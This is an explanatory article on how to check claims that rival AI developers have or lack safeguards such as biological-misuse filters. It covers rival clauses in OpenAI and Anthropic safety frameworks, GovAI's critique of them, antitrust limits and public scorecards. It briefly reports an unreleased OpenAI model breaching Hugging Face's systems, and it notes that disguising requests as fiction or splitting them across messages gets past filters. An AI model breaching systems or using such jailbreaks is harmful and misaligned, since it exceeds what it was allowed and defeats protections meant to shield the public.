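# How to check claims that a rival AI company has, or lacks, a safety measure

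## What a claim about a rival's safeguards says, and what would test it

Companies that build advanced AI systems often comment publicly on one another's safety measures. One may say that a competitor blocks dangerous requests, that it has stopped doing so, or that no other company takes a certain precaution. These claims appear in blog posts, testimony to legislatures and the companies' own safety policies. Outsiders find them hard to check because most of the measures run on private servers or are internal procedures.

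A safeguard is any measure for preventing harm from an AI system, such as a filter that stops certain requests, a rule about what customers may do with a model, or a lock on the files that contain it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines safeguards more narrowly, as technical interventions that developers use to stop people getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes system safeguards, which hold back harmful behaviour from someone who already has access, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous people out. It adds maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time, but does not cover protection against theft of the model. The wider definition is more useful here because companies make claims about all of these measures.

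The companies concerned are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. It defines a developer as a company that trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do, which excludes firms that only resell someone else's model.

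Many AI companies also publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangers the company tests for and which safeguards it will apply. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations that had one in October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, lists twelve in a table of companies that had signed a pledge at a summit in Seoul, and Shanghai AI Lab is the one missing. Anyone who says a company is the only one to do something first has to choose a list of companies to compare it with, and even the obvious lists differ.

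Customers need to know whether a promised safeguard exists before they build on a model, and regulators and investors need to know before they rely on a company's word. AI companies need to know too, because some frameworks contain rival clauses, which make a company's safeguards depend on those of its competitors.

### Five kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that a rival has a safeguard. A claim that a rival lacks one is usually an accusation. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, a post defending its contract for classified military use, that other AI labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. It named no lab and gave no dates. Reducing guardrails is also different from removing them, and a usage policy is itself a safeguard, so OpenAI probably meant that some labs had weakened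 or dropped their technical protections and kept the written ones.

A company may also claim to be the first or only one with a safeguard, as when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Anthropic the only frontier company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms. Or it may claim to have more safeguards than a rival, as OpenAI did when it compared its military contract with Anthropic's. Finally, it may claim that a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own. The rival clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework depends on the word "comparable".

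These claims need different amounts of evidence. To check "has" or "lacks", a checker needs one line of an inventory, which is a list of a company's safeguards with the evidence for each. Checking "more" takes two inventories that use the same rule for what counts as one safeguard, such as whether a filter that screens both questions and answers counts as one or two. Checking "comparable" also takes a shared measure of how well the safeguards work. Checking "first" or "only" takes a census, which is an inventory of the same safeguard across every company or product in a defined group.

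### Company B and its filter

Suppose a competitor says that company B, an invented frontier developer, runs a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The example is realistic, since several developers added safeguards to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining "classifier guards", separate AI models that screen the main model's traffic.

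People use B's model through four routes, called deployment surfaces: a chat app, a programming interface for software developers, a cloud partner that hosts and resells the model, and internal access for B's staff. The competitor's sentence about B can mean at least five things, depending on how far B has rolled out the filter.

*Announced.* In January B publishes a safety framework that promises the filter. At this point readers know only what B intends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

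By March the filter is *built*. B's engineers have trained it and tried it on sample requests, and a visitor to B's offices could see it run. No customer's message has yet passed through it.

*Switched on.* In April B connects the filter to the live chat app. At first, B may let the filter record suspicious requests for some weeks without stopping them, to see how many false alarms it raises. During those weeks the claim "B has a filter" is true, but "B blocks requests" is false.

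*Running on every deployment surface where it should run.* By June the filter covers the app and the programming interface, but the cloud partner runs a copy of the model on its own machines, and B has not yet supplied the filter there. Differences like this are common enough that *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the London research nonprofit GovAI, recommends that developers report on safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model. GovAI notes that safeguards may also differ between classes of customer.

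An outsider who finds an account without the filter can't tell whether the filter is missing "where it should" be present without knowing B's own rule, which B may not have published. Anthropic's policy, for example, provides for trusted users who are exempt from its classifier guards, and it asks developers of highly capable models to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products. If B exempts vetted vaccine researchers on purpose, the filter's absence from their accounts is not a failure, but its absence from the cloud partner's copy is. If B ever released the model's files for download, anyone could run a copy without the filter.

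*Working.* A filter can run everywhere it should and still fail to block harmful requests. Suppose testers send it 100 plainly worded requests for help with a dangerous pathogen and it stops 97. They then disguise the same 100 as fiction, or split them across several messages, and it stops 40. Whether that counts as working depends on whom B meant to stop. A filter with these scores might be adequate against a careless novice but would be a poor defence against a patient expert. The AI Security Institute asks developers to state beforehand what their safeguards must achieve, against whom, and on what assumptions.

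A safeguard can count as "working" even if it sometimes lets a harmful request through, since no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable. The definition also has to account for false alarms. A filter that refused every question about biology would stop all 100 requests in both tests and make the product useless to doctors, which is why GovAI wants developers to publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. A safeguard's score can also get worse as people find new jailbreaks, the tricks that get a request past a model's protections.

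For the most part, each stage requires the one before it. A filter has to be built before it can be turned on, and it has to be on to work. Announcement is the exception, because B could build and run the filter without publishing anything about it. Williams and colleagues give competition, security and confidentiality as reasons a company might keep quiet.

Some safeguards also fit the stages only loosely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body, groups safeguards by function. One group is capability limitation, which means changing the training process, for instance by filtering the training data, so that the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge. Such a measure is part of the model and can't be switched on or off, so checking whether it is in use means checking whether the model on sale had this training.

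Dates also matter. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model, the software around it and the settings. "B has a bioweapons filter" is therefore too vague to test. "On 1 June B's filter was blocking requests in its chat app and its programming interface" gives a stage, two surfaces and a date, so someone could check it.

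### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One observation can confirm that a safeguard is present if it rules out other explanations. If a tester sends B's app a forbidden request on 1 June and a filter stops it, then B had a filter running in that app that day. A refusal alone may not show this, because it could come from a separate filter, from the model's training, or from the model not knowing the answer, and these can look much the same from the outside. A notice that identifies the filter, or an entry in B's server logs, would show that the filter stopped the request.

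Showing that B lacks a filter is harder than showing that it has one. A tester who gets a full answer from the app has shown only that no filter stopped that request in that app at that moment. To show that B has no such filter in operation, the tester would have to check every surface and every class of customer, and rule out a filter that monitors requests without blocking them. To show that B hasn't built one at all, the tester would have to search B's internal systems.

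A claim that only one company has a safeguard combines a claim of presence with claims of absence. Suppose company A says that it alone has a bioweapons filter. One confirmed block by such a filter at company B refutes the claim. To confirm it, a checker has to establish that A has the filter and that every other company in the group lacks one. If the group is the thirteen organisations that had safety frameworks in October 2025, the checker has to establish twelve absences. A checker who is 95 per cent sure of each one, with independent chances of error, can be only about 54 per cent sure of all twelve (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). A claim to be first is even harder to confirm, because the twelve absences have to hold at some past date, and web pages and products have changed since.

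At the later stages, the advantage shifts to B's critic. "B's filter runs on every surface where it should" is a sweeping claim, like one that uses "only". The critic can refute it with one observation, such as the unfiltered copy at the cloud partner, but B's defender needs the complete search to support it. This probably causes much of the confusion in arguments about rivals, where one side points to a blocked request, the other points to an unblocked one, and both can be right.

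### The two errors

A checker can wrongly conclude that a safeguard is present (false presence) or that it is absent (false absence). False presence usually comes from mistaking one stage for the next. For example, someone sees B's January framework and concludes that the filter is running, or tests the chat app in June and assumes the cloud partner's copy is the same. A regulator who made that mistake would stop worrying about B while one version of its model still answered dangerous questions.

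Williams and colleagues describe several causes of false absence besides secrecy. Some measures take effect before release and leave no visible trace in how the model behaves. Different techniques can also achieve the same result, so a checker who looks for a filter and finds none may overlook training that serves the same purpose. Williams and colleagues worry that a company that wrongly concludes a competitor is unprotected may weaken its own protections on that basis.

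A stricter standard of proof reduces one error but increases the other. If a checker credits B with a filter only after seeing it block a request on all four surfaces, the checker will rarely report a false presence but will miss many real safeguards. Which error matters more depends on the decision. A hospital about to build on B's model should worry more about crediting B with too much. A competitor thinking of relaxing its own filter, or a journalist about to accuse B in print, should worry more about crediting B with too little.

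### Ways of checking

A checker can find out in three ways. The first is to compare everything published by or about the company with a fixed list of safeguards, which in B's case would turn up the January promise. The second is to send requests to the deployed product, which would show the chat app's blocks once B had begun refusing requests instead of only recording them. The third is to inspect the company from inside.

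An audit is an examination by an independent party with access to non-public records, systems or staff. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for the part of an audit that checks whether a specific statement or commitment is true, and "evaluation" for measuring how a system or company performs. Some outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, have nearly the same access to a company's systems as an employee. At company B, an embedded evaluator could read the server logs, look up the rule about vaccine researchers, and ask an engineer why the cloud partner's copy has no filter.

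## The view that companies can judge their rivals themselves

Several frontier developers hold that they must judge their competitors' safeguards for themselves, and that they may change their own safeguards based on what they find. If company A blocks requests for help with biological weapons while company B sells an equally capable model that answers them, a would-be attacker can go to B. A has then paid for a filter and annoyed some customers with false alarms, but may have prevented very few attacks.

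Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in its 2026 policy, which describes a collective action problem that no company can solve alone. If one developer paused to build better protections and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. One of its executives told TIME, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

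Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies, rather than rival companies, decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether they have shown it. Until such bodies exist, a company that wants to take its rivals into account has to rely on what it can see.

The argument rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models or tools already pose. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they worry about using a competitor's model as the baseline. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks did so, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under Meta's definition, for example, one of its models reaches the "critical" threshold only if some catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means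 that a rival's unprotected model with the same abilities could keep Meta's model below the threshold.

### The clauses of 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

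The rival clause applies when another developer releases a High or Critical model without "comparable" safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

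OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether the safeguards for each launch are good enough. One factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models at the same level, including "any public evidence of the safeguards applied". This resembles a public-evidence test, which counts a safeguard only if a public document shows it. At this stage, OpenAI does not have to confirm anything rigorously or announce that a rival's record influenced the decision. If B kept its filter secret, B's model would look unprotected, and a new OpenAI model would seem to add less risk than it did.

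Anthropic began with a much narrower exception. As Williams and colleagues recount, its 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024 and kept that version in May 2025. The company "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate. The clause set no standard of proof and, unlike OpenAI's, did not require the company to stay ahead of the rival.

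Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It dropped that line in September, but the new version still allows the company to lower its recommended security (the protection of model files against theft) when a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

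### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its clause. Version 3 of its policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, including classifier guards against biological misuse, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Appendix A describes three scenarios in which competitors' conduct gives Anthropic extra duties.

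*Anthropic in the lead* applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, even without clear evidence that the lead is gone.

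*Competitors have strong safety measures* applies when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as its "best efforts" can establish what that is, and delay its own work until it does. The duty does not apply if even one of these competitors lacks a convincing argument.

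*General upleveling* is the only scenario that does not depend on highly capable models, so it is the most likely to apply to something like B's filter. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and it could match that safeguard at comparable or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

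Anthropic still allows comparisons that work in its favour. If it finds that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, it must publish a competitive landscape analysis, which sets out what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the published risk report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board, must approve it too. These approvals are a check on the decision, but directors can't inspect a competitor's systems any better than the staff who wrote the analysis.

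A model is "highly capable" when it meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, either because it can replace all of the company's researchers and engineers or because it is part of a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and that the day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The filing does not name the future models or say when they will arrive. Still, the two scenarios about highly capable models can no longer be treated as distant, and Anthropic may soon have to decide what it knows about its competitors.

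### Later changes, and whether anyone has used a clause

Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July 2026 and logged no change to the scenarios. It did state explicitly that it may pause when none of them applies, and it twice redefined the research threshold on which "highly capable" depends. In November, Zinner found nothing on the company's policy page more recent than an August risk report, so the July version still seems to be in force. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a planned policy on the speed of AI development.

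OpenAI's position is less settled. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own post from that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not mention the 2025 rival clause. In late September, the company was still "working on a framework" for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The 2025 clause therefore seems to remain in effect until OpenAI publishes a replacement.

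OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, so outsiders should hear about it. Its August post contains no such announcement and instead describes added precautions. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and extended its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models needed no pause, provided that it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So at least one developer has slowed down while a close competitor did not, which counts somewhat against the idea that competition prevents companies from acting alone, though two weeks is a short test.

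The changelog of Anthropic's policy doesn't record a use of its old clause either, but the company achieved part of the same effect by rewriting the policy. It dropped a commitment to hold back unless its own safeguards were adequate, citing competition. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses it of breaking promises that people had relied on. Anthropic changed the rule because of a situation it expected but had not yet seen, and it never had to show that a particular rival lacked a particular safeguard.

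### How sure a company has to be

The clauses use different words for the evidence a company needs.

| Clause | What the company must establish | Standard named | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2025, rival clause | A rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | "rigorously confirm" | OpenAI keeps its safeguards |
| OpenAI 2025, launch decisions | What safeguards rivals apply | "public evidence" | Unseen safeguards do not count |
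| Anthropic 2025 | A rival has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures | None | Anthropic uses its judgement |
| Anthropic 2026, in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | "clear evidence" | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic 2026, strong competitors | All such competitors can argue convincingly that risk is contained | "strong evidence", then "best efforts" | No duty to match them |
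| Anthropic 2026, general upleveling | One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | "strong evidence" | No duty to catch up |
| Anthropic 2026, landscape analysis | How competitors' models and safeguards compare | "what we know" | The analysis uses whatever is known |

Neither company defines these phrases or attaches a probability to them, so it is hard to say whether "clear" evidence is meant to be better than "strong" evidence. "Rigorously confirm" sounds the most demanding, since it suggests a procedure and a result. The more important difference is what happens when the evidence is in doubt. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has strong proof, so a stricter standard would make it more cautious. The same change would leave Anthropic less constrained, because its extra duties don't apply until it has strong proof.

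Suppose Company B has a filter that stops 97 of 100 plainly worded requests for help with a pathogen, but has never announced it. Company A, whose own filter stops 99, finds no trace of B's and concludes that B has none. If A has a clause like OpenAI's, it may now switch to a cheaper filter that stops 70. A believes it is still more protective than B, as its policy requires, but it is now much less protective. The same mistake lets A reduce its protection and makes A think it has met the condition meant to limit the reduction, so a great deal depends on the clause's words "rigorously confirm".

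If A has a policy like Appendix A instead, overlooking B's filter does less harm. A has no duty to match a filter it can't see, so it doesn't change its own safeguards, and the public misses out on an improvement. Wrongly crediting B with a filter mostly costs A money under either kind of clause. The exception is when A delays a powerful model because it wrongly thinks that every rival is careful. A reckless rival may then take the lead, which is the outcome that Anthropic fears.

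The landscape analysis works more like the older clauses, because if A overlooks a rival's safeguard, A's own release looks less harmful by comparison. It also has the loosest standard of evidence in Anthropic's policy. The higher level of approval makes up for some of this, but only if the board and the trust ask how hard the staff looked for rivals' safeguards.

### GovAI's objections

The fullest criticism of these clauses is by Williams and colleagues, published for GovAI in October 2025, when the older versions were in force. They break the reasoning into three steps that a company must get right before it can safely lower a safeguard.

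The company must establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, which developers struggle to do even with their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 while it was still working out whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. If it overestimates the danger, it gains an unjustified excuse to relax its own safeguards.

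The next step is to find out whether the rival has equivalent safeguards. Secrecy and the other usual causes of false absence make this hard. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to be able to measure a competitor's. Companies may also be inclined to overrate their own measures and underrate other people's, and commercial pressure strengthens that tendency. This step could save the company money, which gives its staff a strong reason to stop searching early. None of the frameworks explained how the company would make the comparison.

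Finally, the company must show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For misuse, this depends on how attackers behave. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and B's model really is unprotected. If all 100 know this and can easily switch to B, A's filter stops nobody, so A can drop it without harm. If 30 of them know only A's more famous product, dropping the filter gives dangerous help to 30 more people. Attackers may also do better with two unprotected models than with one, if the models have different strengths.

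Other dangers fit the argument even less well. The number of people who get harmful medical advice from a chatbot depends on how many use a badly protected one, so a second such product adds victims. Each risky model also adds its own chance of a disaster through loss of control over an AI system. Two models with a 1 per cent chance each make such a disaster nearly twice as likely as one does, before counting any interaction between them.

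Williams and colleagues argue that standards could erode even if companies made no mistakes. A single careless developer could prompt the others to relax their standards at once. Or each company could make a small reduction that looked reasonable on its own, and nobody would notice the total. They point out that an aviation company could hardly cite a competitor's higher number of passenger deaths to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures. The excuse might also fail in court. A company that adopted a protection against a known risk and then removed it would find it hard to call the resulting harm unforeseeable, and some courts hold several contributors liable even when none of them could have prevented the harm alone.

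### The companies' answer

OpenAI had tried to answer some of these objections in the clause, six months before GovAI published them. Because a company must stay more protective than its rival, two companies with the same clause can't take turns undercutting each other. But the clause only requires a company to be slightly more protective than the least careful developer, which may have no such clause. The test for overall risk also applies to each adjustment separately, so it does little to stop small reductions from adding up.

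Anthropic's rewrite, four months after the GovAI brief, goes further. In it, the company concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. In Appendix A's scenarios, a rival's safeguard can only raise Anthropic's obligations, which makes this lack of information less dangerous. Anthropic must also admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks others already pose. It hopes that competitors will invest in "legible" demonstrations of safety, which would make the missing evidence easier to get.

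Anthropic also disputes that comparison mainly drags standards down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because talented recruits favour companies that have them. He asks new staff to tell the employers they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic, and reports that those employers soon become more interested in it. His own account is the only evidence for this, and recruits can only spread practices they can see.

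Anthropic is close to its critics on the hardest question, whether rivals can verify each other's conduct. In June 2026 it argued that companies should slow down together only if each could check that the others had done so, and warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Quartz (2026) reported. Many safeguards are just as hard to see from outside. The companies make a good case for paying attention to rivals but have not shown that they can judge them accurately, and Amodei now wants legislation with compulsory audits and embedded evaluators.

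### What the law lets rivals tell each other

A company could avoid much of this guesswork by asking its competitors, but antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but a court may treat it as evidence of an agreement or as a way of maintaining one. Lawyers therefore worry most about facts that would help rivals coordinate, such as costs and plans for unreleased products.

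Those are some of the facts Appendix A calls for. To apply general upleveling, Anthropic has to compare its costs with what a safeguard cost a competitor. The other two scenarios depend on what competitors will "soon develop". Test results for a model already on sale are less sensitive, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines agreements to halt development, where the legal risk is greatest, but much of its reasoning also applies to safeguards. Such an agreement would need duties to notify, ways of verifying and penalties for cheating, and these same terms would prove to a court that the agreement exists. Companies that each act on their own raise little legal concern, while a formal agreement might be illegal whatever its purpose. Felstead finds it more defensible for each company to sign a separate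 contract with the same auditor, although one company's failed test could still delay another's product.

Safety is not a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks the uncertainty deters cooperation that judges might eventually allow, because even a company that expected to win might not want to spend years in court facing triple damages.

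Subscribers to four AI services brought such a case in September 2026. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow AI development, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. This favours the rival clauses, since a company that studies its competitors and then changes its own safeguards has not made an agreement with anyone. But the plaintiffs base their claim of an agreement largely on public statements, and Appendix A is a public statement about what Anthropic will do if its competitors behave in certain ways. It is unclear whether a court would see any similarity.

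CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reported that Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead would like them to address safety work specifically. A statute requiring the precautions would protect companies more clearly than guidance, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Without guidance or a statute, a company's safest course is to learn about its rivals as any outsider would, by reading their publications and testing their products.

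## The view that the public record is enough

Several groups of researchers have made scorecards of AI companies from what the companies publish. They draw up a list of safety practices, search each company's publications, and record which practices they can find.

People who build scorecards have good reasons for relying on public documents, which anyone can read. If two companies disagree about whether company B filters requests for help with biological weapons, both can read B's pages, and so can a journalist or a hospital with no contacts at any of the three. A scorecard also applies the same list to every company, including the accuser, whereas a company attacking a rival can pick the one safeguard the rival lacks and leave out its own gaps. And if the researchers publish the passage behind each score, anyone who doubts a score can check the passage or produce a document that the researchers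 missed.

Scorecards count only public evidence, so an unpublished safeguard earns no credit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, defend this test as fair because the companies they studied made their promises in public and can raise their scores by publishing more. They concede that only one of the eight promises obliged the companies to publish anything. A company could therefore fulfil the other seven without publishing evidence and score nothing for them.

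### From a promise to a score

The promises date from July 2023, when the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The text is three pages long and often vague, so Wang and colleagues first turned it into yes-or-no questions, called indicators.

For example, the companies promised to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers split this promise into three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. The other commitments had two to seven indicators each, for a total of 30. Some indicators needed a further rule. For instance, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, the staff who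 deal with abuse of a product. The researchers gave credit if a company named such a team and its documents showed the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

The next step is to choose the companies and a cut-off date for evidence. Wang and colleagues assessed all 16 signatories and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship model on that date.

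They then searched for evidence on every pair of company and indicator, 16 × 30 = 480 searches in all. Without this rule, a researcher could look hard for a favourite company's safeguards and give up early on the others. The team began by gathering each company's main documents, such as technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks, then put the same question about each pair to an AI search service and read the pages it returned. They accepted only what a company had deliberately disclosed about itself, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

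Two of the researchers separately scored every pair 1 or 0, noting a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. About 53 per cent of the final scores are 1s. Two people assigning 1s at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The team then released all 480 scores with the reasons and references for each.

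Some researchers also let the companies reply. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, gave developers four weeks to correct the entries on their products. About 23 per cent responded, but only 4 of 30 offered substantive comments. Replies can catch mistakes, but a lack of reply doesn't confirm that an entry is correct.

The meaning of a 1 depends on the rule for awarding it. Suppose the indicator is "Does the company have a filter against biological misuse?" and company B's January framework promises one. If the researchers accept a promise as evidence, B gets a 1 in January, before it has built anything. If they require a document describing the filter in operation, B gets a 0 until it publishes one, even in June, when the filter covers both the app and the programming interface. A 1 could therefore mean that B has announced a filter or that B says the filter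 is running, so a reader who wants to use the score to settle an argument about B also needs to know the rule.

### Sixteen companies at the end of 2024

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic had 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. The other ten companies ranged from 16 for IBM to 4 for Apple. The average was 16 and the median 15.

The six leaders were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. They averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the rest. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary practices were already closer to the promises. Another possible explanation is that large AI developers publish many technical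 documents, and it is hard to tell from documents whether a company does more or just writes more about what it does.

The scores also varied a lot between commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score, 16 companies | Met by OpenAI | Met by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 4 | 4 |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | 5 | 7 |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | 3 | 2 |
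| Share safety information | 4 | 53% | 4 | 4 |
| Test models for dangers | 3 | 35% | 3 | 3 |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 2 | 0 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 2 | 2 |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 2 | 2 |

Half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, and many of these got full marks because the promise didn't apply to them, which inflated the average in the top row. Among the eight that did make such models, the average was 83.9 per cent, still the highest of any commitment.

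The last row has two averages because Wang and colleagues give two different scores for Palantir, a data-analysis company. Their text lists Palantir among eleven companies that score zero for protecting model weights, but their tables give it full marks. The average is 17 per cent using the score in the text and 23 per cent using the one in the tables, and the paper reports both. Palantir's total also differs, at 36.7 per cent in the text and 47 per cent in the table, a gap of exactly three indicators.

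The researchers published every cell, so a reader can find this mistake in a few minutes, which is an advantage over a private assessment. But someone could also quote that one cell as evidence that Palantir has a programme for detecting insider threats, when the text names Anthropic as the only company that reported one.

All of these scores are based on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Since then, OpenAI has replaced its safety framework and Anthropic has rewritten its own. A company that cites its 2024 score today is relying on evidence nearly two years old.

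### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and broader. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July, using evidence up to 3 June. It assessed nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It chose them based on a public ranking of models, continued investment in advanced systems, and the inclusion of at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

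The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable AI), governance, and information sharing. For each indicator, the institute's staff write a short description of what they found about each company, rather than a yes-or-no answer. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they also use news reports, test results from outside researchers, and the companies' answers to a survey.

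Seven outside experts read these descriptions and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic led in five of the six domains, and OpenAI led in risk assessment.

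These grades are harder to check than 1s and 0s. The institute publishes the descriptions, so a reader can dispute the facts, but it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Outsiders can't see how a reviewer got from the facts to a grade. OpenAI's grade is also slightly inconsistent, with a C in the table of results and a C+ in the text.

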